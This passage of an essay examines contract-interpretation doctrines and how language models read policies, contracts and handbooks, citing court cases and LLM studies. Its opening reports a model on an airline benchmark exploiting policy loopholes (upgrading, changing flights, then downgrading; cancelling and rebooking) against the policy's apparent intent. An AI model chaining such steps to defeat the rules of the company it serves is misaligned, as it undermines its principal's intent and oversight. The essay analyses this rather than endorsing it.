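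In its announcement, Anthropic praised the solution as insightful and legitimate. But in the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic described the upgrade as one of two loopholes that the model exploited against the apparent intent of the policy. The other was to cancel a booking and make a new one, on the theory that this was not a modification.

A plain-meaning court would probably not fault the upgrade. It would start with the words, and at that stage it would consider the airline's intent only as far as the document showed it. The ban covers basic economy, and a customer who has paid for economy no longer holds a basic economy ticket. If the airline wanted the ban to still apply after an upgrade, it could have applied it to tickets "originally booked" in basic economy. The result also makes commercial sense, because a customer who pays the economy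 price gets the flexibility that comes with it.

The doubt comes from the words "without changing the flights". They may describe a single transaction, in which the cabin changes and the flights stay the same, or set a lasting condition, so that anyone who upgrades must keep the original flights. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls the phrase "scope-ambiguous" and notes that the policy leaves open whether the original booking class still applies after an upgrade. It describes a customer booked from Newark to Los Angeles through Miami who could switch to a nonstop flight. GPT-5 and a Mistral model treated an upgrade as the way to make the change, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the ban as still in force. A court that found the phrase ambiguous would then hear evidence of the airline's purpose, and the airline might well win.

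The system card mentions a further, optional step that is harder to defend, in which the model moved the customer back to a lower cabin after changing the flights. The customer could then end up with a basic economy ticket on new flights and a refund of the fare difference. Each step fits the policy's wording on its own, but together the steps leave the ban with almost no effect, which a court reading the policy as a whole would hesitate to accept.

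The airline could object to the upgrade even if a court would uphold it. A court decides what the customer is entitled to, but the model was working for the airline and arguably should have asked before offering a route the airline might not want. According to Anthropic, the behavior disappeared when the policy said it was meant to prevent every path to a modification, including indirect ones. Employers can clarify their own policies in the same way. If a company requires approval for purchases over $500 and an employee buys a $900 chair in two payments of $450, the rule's wording may not cover the purchase. The company could fix this by adding that the limit applies to an item's total cost.

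### Whom the rule protects

The rule favors drafters who choose their words carefully. In the New York cases, the judges stressed that the parties were sophisticated businesses that could have written down whatever they wanted. An employee who receives a handbook had no chance to write its terms, and Silverstein notes that some scholars would interpret commercial contracts differently from consumer and employment agreements for this sort of reason. The argument for the rule is therefore stronger for vendor terms negotiated between two companies than for a handbook a company wrote for its staff.

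But employers can also lose under the rule. The Pittsburgh school could not read its definition of a weapon to include a pencil. Suppose the company's handbook had promised up to $60 "per calendar day", and the finance director insisted, after seeing the claim, that everyone had always understood this to mean 24 hours. A plain-meaning reader would disregard the finance director and, leaving aside the claim's lateness, pay the $95. This protection is valuable to employees where the company holds most of the emails and can decide which ones the AI sees.

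Whether the rule helps an employee depends largely on which side the excluded evidence would have favored. In the meal claim as it stands, the rule excludes the employee's best evidence, the late payments.

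## Reading words in context

Contextualism is the view that the meaning of words depends on the circumstances in which people used them. A contextualist judge looks at outside evidence before deciding whether the text is ambiguous, because the evidence may reveal an ambiguity not noticeable from the text alone. In the meal claim, a contextualist would read the handbook together with the onboarding slide and the three years of late payments.

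### The turbine cover

In 1960 Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, hired the contractor Thomas Drayage to remove and replace the metal cover of a steam turbine. The contractor agreed to "indemnify" the utility "against all loss, damage, expense and liability" resulting from injury to property. The cover fell and damaged the turbine's rotor, and the utility sued for the $25,144.51 it had spent on repairs.

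The contractor argued that the clause covered only other people's property, not the utility's. It offered to prove this with admissions by the utility's agents and with its own conduct under similar contracts between the two companies. The trial judge remarked that the clause used "the classic language for a third party indemnity provision", but held that the clause's plain meaning included the utility's property and refused to hear the evidence.

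In *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.*, the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to one. Traynor (1968) argued in the opinion that a judge who reads only the text still relies on outside evidence, namely the judge's own education and experience of language. If the parties used a word differently, the judge will hold them to a meaning they never intended. Even words that look unambiguous to an outsider can have a different meaning in a contract. California courts had already found that "ton" in one lease meant 2,240 pounds instead of the statutory 2,000, and that "north" in a contract dividing mining claims meant magnetic north.

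Under Traynor's test, a court admits outside evidence if it is relevant to prove a meaning to which the words are "reasonably susceptible". To apply the test, the judge has to take at least a preliminary look at all credible evidence of the parties' intentions. The evidence still cannot add to the contract or contradict it. In the meal claim, the late payments could not turn "30 days" into 45 under this test either, but they might show what the company does when someone misses the deadline.

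The earlier history of the case supports Traynor's doubts about plain meaning. Klass (2016), in *On Plain Meaning and Pacific Gas*, notes that an intermediate court also relied on the clause's plain meaning but reached the opposite result from the trial judge. That court used a definition of indemnity in California's Civil Code that did not cover damage to the utility's own turbine. However, the contractor could have won without a new rule. Traynor added in a footnote that the clause was ambiguous on its face, so even a court following the plain meaning rule should have admitted the evidence.

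### A clear contract and an expensive hearing

Twenty years later, Alex Kozinski, a federal appeals judge, had to apply Traynor's test to a contract that seemed perfectly clear. An insurance company and two law firms had formed a partnership, Trident Center, to build an office complex in California. According to Quimbee's *Trident Center v. Connecticut General Life Insurance Co*, the partnership borrowed $56 million for 15 years at 12.25 percent, with no right to prepay in the first 12 years. When cheaper loans became available, Trident wanted to refinance. The contract let the lender charge a 10 percent fee if a default led to early repayment, and Trident argued that this clause allowed it to repay at any time by paying the fee.

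Kozinski thought the text ruled this out. But California law governed the loan, so he sent the case back to let Trident offer evidence that the parties had agreed to something else. Martin and Shatz (1996), in *Oral History*, quote his complaint that the California approach cast "a long shadow of uncertainty over all transactions" under the state's law. A lender can't be sure a court will enforce a well-drafted clause until the court has heard what the parties remember about the negotiations, which gives a borrower that regrets its bargain a reason to sue.

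Fish replies in *The Law Wishes to Have a Formal Existence* that Kozinski's own opinion undermines his claim. Kozinski needed several arguments to show that the loan terms were clear, including one about why defaults ought to be unpleasant for borrowers. Fish is right that finding a plain meaning takes some interpretation. But this doesn't answer the complaint about cost, because a reading can depend on background assumptions and still be predictable enough for both sides to avoid a hearing.

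### What is chicken?

In 1957 a Swiss company ordered frozen "chicken" in two sizes from a New York exporter. The larger birds were stewing chickens, but the buyer had expected young birds for broiling and frying. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, Friendly (1960) found the word ambiguous on its own, so he could have considered outside evidence even under the plain meaning rule. The case is useful because it shows how a careful judge weighs such evidence.

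The buyer relied on its cables, which were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". It claimed to have avoided the German "Huhn" because that word includes stewing birds. The exporter's representative testified that he had asked the buyer's go-between what kind of chickens the buyer wanted and was told "any kind of chickens". Witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed about what the word meant. One of the buyer's witnesses said that "chicken" meant a broiler to him, but he wrote "broiler" in his own orders when he wanted one.

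Two other pieces of evidence favored the exporter. The contract called for government-inspected birds, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound when young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and it could hardly have expected the exporter to sell at a loss.

Friendly dismissed the claim because the buyer had the burden of proving the narrower meaning of "chicken" and, even with all this evidence, had not done so. He did not decide that the word had one correct meaning. An AI that collects context needs a similar default for cases where the evidence leaves the question open.

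The account of the go-between's remark also came from only one side. The go-between was not there to contradict the exporter's representative, so Friendly compared the testimony with the representative's sworn statements from the year before the trial and found no clear inconsistency. A manager's email about what "everyone understood" is the same kind of one-sided account, and an AI that finds one usually has nothing to check it against.

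### "Permanent" pay at Tesco

English courts also read contracts in context, but they limit what counts as context. Burrows and Simler (2024), in *Tesco Stores Ltd v Union of Shop, Distributive and Allied Workers*, quote the standard test from *Investors Compensation Scheme* (1998). Under that test, a contract means what it would convey to a reasonable person with the background knowledge reasonably available to the parties when they made it. Courts disregard what either side privately intended and generally exclude evidence of negotiations. In *Arnold v Britton* (2015), the UK Supreme Court enforced a service charge on holiday chalets that rose by 10 percent every year, because a bad bargain is no reason to depart from the natural meaning of the words. *Wood v Capita* (2017) treats text and context as complementary, with more weight on the text when skilled professionals drafted it.

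Tesco, a British supermarket chain, was closing a warehouse in 2007 and wanted its experienced staff to move to new sites about 45 miles away instead of taking redundancy payments. It agreed with their union that those who moved would receive "retained pay" to make up the difference between their old and new terms. For the employees who later sued, this was 32 to 39 percent of their wages. Under the collective agreement, retained pay would "remain a permanent feature" of their entitlement.

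In 2021 Tesco decided to end retained pay. Staff could accept 18 months' retained pay in advance, or Tesco would dismiss them and rehire them without it. Their contracts allowed Tesco to dismiss them on notice for any reason. Tesco argued that "permanent" meant only for as long as the contract lasted, and that the word merely prevented the union from bargaining the pay away.

The employees pointed to documents from 2007. In a question-and-answer sheet, Tesco had told them that retained pay would last "for as long as you are employed by Tesco in your current role". A joint statement with the union described it as "guaranteed for life". The trial judge relied on these documents and ruled for the employees, but the Court of Appeal found them too imprecise and ruled for Tesco.

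The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the employees. Burrows and Simler began with the text and noted that on Tesco's reading the word "permanent" added nothing, since every contractual benefit ends with the contract. They then considered why Tesco had made the promise. It wanted people to relocate, and neither side could reasonably have meant Tesco to be free to cancel the pay whenever it suited the business. The court therefore implied a term, meaning it recognized one the parties had left unstated, that Tesco could not dismiss employees to end their retained pay. Tesco could still dismiss them for misconduct or redundancy. The 2007 documents reinforced this conclusion, but the judges declined to take "guaranteed for life" literally.

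Lord Reed agreed with the result but thought that "permanent" itself meant only that the pay would last as long as the employment. In his view, context helped the employees by supporting an implied limit on the dismissal clause. English courts imply such a term only if the contract needs it to work or if it is too obvious to need stating. By that standard, an AI should hesitate to read an unwritten forfeiture into the 30-day meal deadline, since the deadline can work without one.

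Tesco had helped write the explanations and had given them to the people deciding whether to move. Both sides therefore had the same papers, which was an advantage for the employees. An AI that searches only current policies would miss a question-and-answer sheet from 2007, even if the pay term the sheet explained were still in force.

### The case for less evidence

In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argue that most companies would prefer courts to use very little evidence when interpreting contracts between businesses. By default, a court would consider only the contract, an account of how the parties performed it, a dictionary and the interpreter's general knowledge. Parties that want a court to consider more can ask for that in the contract.

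Suppose a contract, read correctly, entitles a supplier to $100,000. With little evidence, a court would award $80,000 half the time and $120,000 the other half. More evidence would narrow the range to between $95,000 and $105,000 but cost the parties $10,000. The average award is $100,000 either way, so a company with many contracts can expect judicial errors to balance out and would rather save the $10,000. A broad search for evidence also helps a party that regrets its deal, because that party can look through the negotiations for a remark that supports a more convenient meaning, and the court may accept that meaning.

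AI mainly weakens the premise about cost, although somebody still has to gather the records. The risk of self-serving evidence remains and may grow, because a manager can write a memo about "our long-standing practice" in a minute and save it where the AI will find it.

Errors don't balance out if one side supplies most of the evidence. If the correct payment for an overnight trip is $95 and the AI always pays $60, employees lose $35,000 over 1,000 trips. Reading more emails from the same managers would make the AI more consistent without making it more accurate. A single error can also harm an employee more than it harms a large company. The Tesco claimants had taken out mortgages based on incomes that included retained pay.

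Schwartz and Scott limited their argument to firms, so it is a poor argument for reading a handbook narrowly. It is fairly persuasive for negotiated vendor terms, where both sides have lawyers and can say in advance which evidence they want a court to consider.

### Document retrieval as a rule of evidence

When a policy-reading AI answers a question, a search system usually selects passages that seem relevant, and the model bases its answer on those rather than on every company document. Someone decides in advance which folders the system can search, how far back it goes and how many passages it returns. These settings work like rules of evidence, because a document outside the search cannot affect the answer.

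In court, the parties can see what the judge excludes. The contractor in the turbine case knew which evidence the trial judge had refused to hear, and it won its appeal on that point. An employee who receives $60 from an AI, however, may not know that the system never searched the onboarding slides. Perhaps nobody meant to exclude them. The IT department may have connected the finance team's shared mailbox because it was easy to add and left out staff chats to protect privacy.

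That is a good reason to leave out the chats, but leaving them out affects whose understanding the AI sees. Managers write memos about policies, while employees mostly learn how a rule works by asking a colleague. Even an AI with access to every official record would therefore see more of the employer's side. A court quoted in Open Casebook's *The Parol Evidence Rule* feared that, without limits on outside evidence, judges would enforce the story told by the more persuasive litigant. When the system contains only the employer's files, the employer's account can prevail without being persuasive.

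The meal claim shows how much the choice of documents matters. If the company connects the AI to the finance department's files, the AI will find an email in which the finance director tells managers to treat an overnight trip as one day, and a spreadsheet that lists each late payment as a "goodwill exception". If the company instead gives the AI what employees received, it will find the onboarding slide, payment notices for late claims that mentioned no exception, and a message in which a team leader told travelers they had $60 for each date.

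| Question | Finance department's files | Documents employees received |
|---|---|---|
| What is a "day"? | An overnight trip counts as one day | Each date has its own $60 limit |
| What happens to late claims? | The company pays some as a favor | The company pays them without objection |
| Likely payment | $0, or $60 as another favor | $95 |

Every document in the example is genuine, and both sets describe the same late payments. The AI could reason well from each set and reach opposite results. Researchers have begun to test how models use outside evidence, but even a model that weighs this evidence perfectly can consider only the documents it receives.

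Giving the AI both sets would expose the conflict without resolving it. The English test would help because it counts only background that was reasonably available to both parties, which would exclude the finance director's email and the private notes about goodwill. But a strict version would also exclude payments to other employees unless people generally knew about them, and those payments are the claimant's best evidence on the deadline.

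A fairer rule for an AI would go further than English law. The AI could use the company's records against the company, much as the contractor in the turbine case wanted to use admissions by the utility's agents, but it could not hold employees to an intention that the company never communicated to them. Courts separately address how much a run of late payments proves through course of dealing, and labor arbitrators do so through past practice.

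A company should write down whichever rule it chooses. Silverstein blames confusion in interpretation doctrine for extra drafting costs, more litigation and more judicial errors, and an AI with no stated rule about evidence could cause similar confusion. The company could also list the documents the AI used for each answer and let the employee add others before the decision becomes final.

Contextualism favors whoever holds the records, unless a procedure such as a lawsuit forces them to share. Some of an employee's evidence, such as a manager's spoken assurance on her first day, may not be on record, so the system can't find it. The company has a similar problem when its AI reads vendor terms. The system can search the company's emails about what "user" meant but not the supplier's internal ones, so it may overestimate the company's chances in a dispute over fees.

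## How language models perform as readers of legal text

An employer's AI can misread documents even when it has been given the right ones. Since 2023, legal scholars have tested how well language models read contracts, insurance policies and court papers. The results depend heavily on the model, and some of the best-known failures come from models that few companies would choose today.

### Asking a model what a contract means

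In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) proposed that courts use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. Their first example was an insurance dispute after Hurricane Katrina, when the levees broke and water covered much of New Orleans. Insurers had excluded damage from "flood", and policyholders argued that the word did not cover water released by human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before ruling that a flood is any inundation, whatever its cause.

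Arbel and Hoffman used ten embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how closely pieces of text are related. They compared the exclusion clause with phrases for natural and man-made causes of flooding. The results didn't separate the two kinds of phrase, which the researchers took as inexpensive support for the court's decision. They left judges to decide whether the word "flood" was clear enough to exclude other evidence.

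They also tested extrinsic evidence, using a 1917 New York case about the construction of a foundry. The contractor stopped work when the owner refused to pay a bill partway through the job. The contractor's letter did not cover the timing of payments, but the two sides may have agreed by phone to payment "in the usual manner", and the contractor claimed that monthly payment was customary. Arbel and Hoffman told two models to assume that payment was normally due only when the work was substantially complete. They then asked how likely it was that the parties had meant monthly payment, adding the evidence one piece at a time. The article's preprint, *Generative Interpretation* (2023), gives these estimates:

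| Evidence | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter alone | 10% | 10% |
| Letter and phone call | 75% | 20% |
| Letter, phone call and trade custom | 95% | 90% |

Arbel and Hoffman advise readers to trust the direction of each change but not the exact figures. Even so, the two models differed widely on the phone call, which raised one model's estimate by 65 points and the other's by 10. A court would also have to decide whether the call happened as the contractor described it, which the models could not check.

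In 2024 a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT in an insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* A contractor had insurance for "landscaping", and the parties disagreed about whether that included installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing the trampoline counted, and it answered yes. The question did not determine the outcome, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, but Newsom described the experiment in a separate opinion. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reasoning that models learn from everything from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people use words. If that were right, a model would be well placed to judge what an employee would reasonably understand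 a handbook to mean.

### Small changes and different answers

In January 2026, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein published a detailed critique, *Generative Misinterpretation*. They argue that the method has a reliability gap, because irrelevant details can change a model's answer. They also argue that it has an epistemic gap, because even a stable answer may not measure what users think it does, such as how the relevant group of people understands a phrase.

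To show the reliability gap, researchers reran several of Arbel and Hoffman's experiments. One concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date applied. Arbel and Hoffman's model had favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI had since withdrawn that model. A later version favored the first filing by more than 2 to 1, but its answer flipped when the sentence it was completing said "the date of the" filing instead of "the" filing. When the researchers presented the two dates as multiple-choice options, GPT-3.5 almost always picked option A, whichever date that was.

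The answers to Newsom's questions were just as unstable. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer about the trampoline. Chance variations in how the model worded its definition of "landscaping" affected the rest of its output. In the flood experiment, they varied two technical settings that the original article had not discussed. Each of the four combinations gave a different result, and one reversed the original finding.

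These reruns used models no newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o already seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but swapping the spouses' names still changed how often they committed to an answer. An employer should test for this directly, because an expense agent whose decisions vary with the claimant's name could be discriminating.

Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 15 models and 138 short insurance disputes. They worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. This makes the models look worse than they were, partly because one wording asked whether the model disagreed with a statement that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people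 too. Most of the models were also small, and several had no training beyond predicting text. GPT-4 did best, giving the same judgment under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

The study also compared the models with ordinary readers, about 30 for each dispute. With the simplest wording, GPT-4's output predicted the majority's view 83 percent of the time, though the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61 percent. In one dispute, a sculptor's cracked bathtub leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered a sudden flow of "water" from an internal source. GPT-4's output strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people agreed. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six too high for legal use. However, the judges in Martínez's experiment matched the non-lawyers'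 majority in only 77 percent of cases, though their questions were different and possibly harder.

A model's answers can also change over time. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes research by Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found their responses inconsistent over time. A company that relies on a supplier's model could therefore pay $95 for an overnight trip in March and $60 in June without changing its handbook.

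### Testing against a known answer

Grimmelman and colleagues also objected that no experiment can show that a model has found the right meaning, because there is no independent record of that meaning. A court's decision binds the parties but does not prove what they intended. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded with a test that has known answers. They took signed contracts, hid a negotiated clause, and asked readers to infer its terms from the rest of the contract.

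The contracts were a talent agency's agreement with a touring rapper, an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, and a tea company's agreement to buy bottles. In the test scenario for the first, the rapper was injured in a fall and canceled a show, and readers had to decide whether the agency could still collect its commission. The hidden clause allowed this unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent.

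The 465 lay readers answered correctly 55 percent of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59 percent. Six language models averaged 88 percent, with scores from 70 percent for GLM 5.1 to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models did worse on follow-up questions about details. In the bottle dispute, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either current prices or the cost of materials and storage. The models answered the main question correctly in 84 runs but never got the follow-up right, usually choosing the contract price that appeared elsewhere in the document.

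Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the models were reading the contracts by asking the same questions without supplying the text. Accuracy fell to 68 percent overall. It fell almost to chance on the rapper's contract but hardly changed on the other two. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general knowledge of what such deals usually look like, and one third from the contract text.

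They then repeated the test on 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models were right 87 percent of the time. The models scored 98 percent on highly standardized promissory notes and 76 percent on employment agreements. The researchers also used another model to classify each hidden clause as following or departing from the usual market or legal term. Accuracy was about 94 percent for the usual terms and 60 percent for the unusual ones.

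That last difference matters a great deal for workplace rules. The meal policy does not specify what happens to a late claim, so a model will probably lean towards what most employers do, which would mean applying a typical handbook instead of this one. If most employers refuse late claims, an employee of an unusually generous company could receive nothing. The same tendency could help an employee whose company is unusually strict.

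The experiment probably makes gaps look easier to fill than they are, because parties who write a clause often leave traces of it elsewhere. For example, under another section of the rapper's contract, a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a rule nobody ever wrote may leave fewer clues. They also exclude gaps that the parties left because they disagreed.

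The terms of a handbook usually aren't bargained for, so hiding a clause from the AI would test whether it can predict what the employer wrote. That ability is useful to an agent trying to carry out the employer's wishes, but the test wouldn't show how employees would reasonably understand the handbook.

Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to wording. In another test, on 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked the models in separate sessions whether one party should win and whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85 percent of the time. An AI might therefore tell an employee that the company should pay her claim and tell her manager that the company may refuse it.

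Asking a second model to check the first offers limited protection, because all six models failed on the same 5 of the 119 contracts and their wrong answers tended to match. On other questions, models can differ widely. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models advised people on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The experiment tested business advice rather than interpretation, but similar leanings could affect how a model fills a gap when the text gives little guidance.

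In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman suggests that parties name a language model in their contract, much as they now choose which state's law applies. Before signing, each side could check how the model fills gaps in the contract. This could work for vendor terms between two companies with lawyers. An employer could do the same with its handbook, but it would choose the model alone and could try several first.

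### Following the rule regardless of sympathy

Legal scholars call judges formalists if they decide by the legal rules alone. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to fairness, policy and the people in front of them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested which description fits a language model by giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions portrayed the defendant more sympathetically, and some made the lower court's decision more consistent with precedent. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, but GPT-4o's decisions depended on precedent and not on the portrayal, as law students' decisions had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like the judges.

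*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports the same formalism in a more ordinary case. A passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming uses the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. They varied the court, the location of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

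GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, and the older GPT-4o scored 90 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it applied the law of the parties' home state every time, even under Wyoming's rule. An AI reading a handbook could make the same kind of mistake if it applied a familiar rule regardless of the one in the document.

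The judges were not swayed by sympathy this time, but they seemed reluctant to use the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the law required it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suspect that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. They also doubt that all the departures were errors, because South Dakota's test lists several factors and a judge could reasonably give more weight to the place of the accident. The gap between GPT-5 and the judges may therefore be smaller than it appears.

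A manager applying a handbook may forgive a late claim from a friend and reject one from someone who complains a lot. A formalist AI would treat both claims alike, which protects employees who are unpopular or bad at pleading their case. The company can also predict what the AI will do and change the rule if it dislikes the result.

The disadvantage of formalism is that people often write rules assuming that someone will bend them. If the employee filed on day 40 because she was in the hospital, most managers would probably pay, and the finance director might be embarrassed if the AI refused. At the university's Ryerson Lecture in April 2026, Posner said that law students are formalists too and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Posner thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which often leave out what influenced the judge. Handbooks also contain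 an official story, such as a 30-day deadline that the company does not enforce.

An employer can avoid some of these problems by writing exceptions into the policy. A formalist AI will follow an instruction to accept late claims after a medical emergency as strictly as it follows the deadline. Vague terms are harder to deal with. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time under South Dakota's flexible test, although Posner and Saran think the test allowed more than one answer. It might also turn "reasonable expenses" into a fixed limit that nobody at the company chose. Employees would get consistent decisions, but they could easily mistake the limit for company policy.

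The courtroom experiments also gave the model much more help than an employee would. GPT-5 received findings of fact, a written argument from each side and the full text of every authority they cited. An employee who asks about a meal claim may type two sentences and leave out the detail that decides the claim. The 100 percent score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do if it first had to find out what happened.

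### Tests on company policies

Most tests that use company policies are set in customer service. The airline policy with the disputed upgrade comes from $\tau^2$-Bench, which builds on $\tau$-Bench. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes $\tau$-Bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A model passes a task if it leaves the company's database exactly as the designers specified and gives the simulated customer the required information. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each $\tau^2$-Bench task requires the model either to refuse a request the policy forbids or to carry out a permitted one correctly.

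This is closer to an HR assistant's work than a war crimes appeal is, because the model has to gather facts and act on a private set of rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the rules are explicit, such as refund policies and change fees. The tests are less useful for measuring interpretation, because the designers must choose one right answer in advance. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the upgrade task with a reading that a court might well have accepted. If a similar test used the meal claim and its designers had chosen $95 as the right answer, a model that noticed the ambiguity and referred the claim to a person would fail.

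The scores have other problems. *J-tau* (2026) reports that $\tau$-Bench still contains some tasks that are impossible or have no single fixed answer, and that its scoring overestimates some models. *Lost in Simulation* warns that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. An upset employee who misremembers the date of a trip may be harder to deal with than a simulated customer following written instructions.

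A successor, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), gives AI models a business's records, existing code and a client with requirements, and asks them to build a customer-service agent. Many employers are in a similar position, with their rules scattered across old records. The best setup used Claude Opus 5, and its agents passed 23.9 percent of the simulations, while a reference version built by human experts passed 82.2 percent. An agent can fail because of faulty code as well as a misread policy, so the scores measure more than reading. But they suggest that a company shouldn't expect an AI to turn a folder of old policies and emails into a reliable policy agent on its own.

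A company can test a model more directly on its own handbook. It could describe the meal claim as the employee, her manager and the finance team might each put it, change the employee's name, and run every version several times. If the model's answer varies between $95 and $60, a person should review the rule. The company would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. Consistent answers would not prove that the model's reading is right.

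## Contra proferentem: reading ambiguity against the drafter

Sometimes two meanings still seem reasonable after a court has studied the text and heard the evidence, but the court has to decide for one side. In the chicken case, Friendly ruled against the buyer because the buyer had the burden of proof. Under contra proferentem, the court instead adopts the reasonable meaning that is worse for the drafter.

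Section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) applies the rule against the party that "supplies the words" or "from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". Suppose a company tells contractors to submit "biweekly" timesheets and withholds a fee from a contractor who submitted one every two weeks instead of twice a week. Both meanings are in the dictionary. If nothing else shows which one the company meant, the contractor gets the fee.

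### Why the drafter loses

One justification is that the rule gives drafters a reason to write clearly. The company could easily have written "twice a week", and it was better placed than the contractor to notice the ambiguity. The Institute's commentary adds that a drafter may leave a term obscure on purpose and decide later which meaning to assert.

The other justification is that the rule protects the weaker party. People who write a contract alone tend to favor their own interests, and someone who can only accept or refuse the terms cannot negotiate fairer ones.

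Both justifications usually apply to a handbook, but they don't always apply together. If a five-person startup writes the contract for selling its software to a bank, only the incentive argument supports reading the contract against the startup. The president of Pine River State Bank, who based his handbook on a model from a seminar, may never have noticed its ambiguities. Penalizing him would do little to improve his drafting, but his employees needed protection as much as any other employees did.

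### A last resort

Courts traditionally use contra proferentem only after other methods have failed. The US Supreme Court explained why in *Lamps Plus, Inc. v. Varela* (2019). A hacker had tricked someone at Lamps Plus, a lighting retailer, into disclosing tax information about roughly 1,300 employees. Somebody then filed a false return in the name of one employee, Frank Varela, who sued on behalf of the group. The arbitration agreement Varela had signed when he started work did not clearly provide for group claims. A federal appeals court read this ambiguity against Lamps Plus, the drafter, and allowed a group arbitration.

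The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that contra proferentem applies only when a court cannot tell what the parties intended. It then decides which side should lose on policy grounds, such as unequal bargaining power. Federal arbitration law requires a party's actual consent to group arbitration, and contra proferentem can't establish consent because it doesn't depend on what the parties intended. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that the rule was an ordinary part of state contract law and applied to all contracts alike. The ruling concerns group arbitration, so courts can still use the doctrine for other ambiguities in employment documents.

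Roberts's description matters for how an AI explains its answers. A system that pays $95 under contra proferentem makes the employer bear the cost of an unclear word, without establishing that "day" means a calendar day. An honest notice would tell the employee that the policy is unclear and that the company resolves such doubts in employees' favor.

In insurance disputes, many American courts apply the rule as soon as they find the text ambiguous, without hearing evidence of what the parties meant. This approach has some appeal for an AI that sees mainly the employer's files, because it would prevent the finance director's private emails from being used to decide what the policy means. But it would also exclude evidence that helps employees, such as a record of generous payments.

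Courts are much less willing to use the doctrine when experienced parties negotiated the contract. In *Persimmon Homes v Ove Arup* (2017), the English Court of Appeal gave it a very limited role in commercial contracts between parties of equal bargaining power. Companies often add a clause stating that neither side counts as the drafter. Both sides settle the wording of a collective agreement, but labor arbitrators sometimes read an unclear clause against the side that proposed it.

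### Ambiguity that drafters choose to keep

Boardman (2006) argues in *Contra Proferentem* that insurers often keep unclear clauses after losing cases over them, although the incentive argument implies that drafters who lose will rewrite their terms. Once courts have interpreted a clause, the insurer knows what it means in practice and can set its premiums accordingly. New wording might be clearer to customers, but it could bring new lawsuits because no court has ruled on it. Lawyers who know the cases understand the old clause, but a policyholder who reads only the policy may not.

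Most employers have less reason to keep unclear wording, because no court has interpreted their meal policy. But a policy-reading AI could give them a reason. If the system has treated "day" as a calendar day in 3,000 claims, the finance team knows how much that reading costs and may see no need to clarify the wording. An employee who reads the handbook without asking the AI may still assume a single $60 cap and skip dinner.

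The company can reduce this problem by publishing the AI's settled readings next to the policy. It could also have the AI record each phrase it reads against the company and the amount paid as a result. An insurer learns that a clause is unclear when it loses a lawsuit, perhaps years after writing it, but an employer could review this record every month. Ramp's customers tightened their policies in response to its agent's suggestions, which is modest evidence that drafters respond to quick feedback, but Ramp's figures do not show whether losing money would have the same effect.

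### Work rules and the anxious reader

American labor law has a related doctrine for work rules. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, protects the right of private-sector employees to act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. An employer can violate this right by keeping a rule that discourages employees from using it, even if nobody has enforced the rule.

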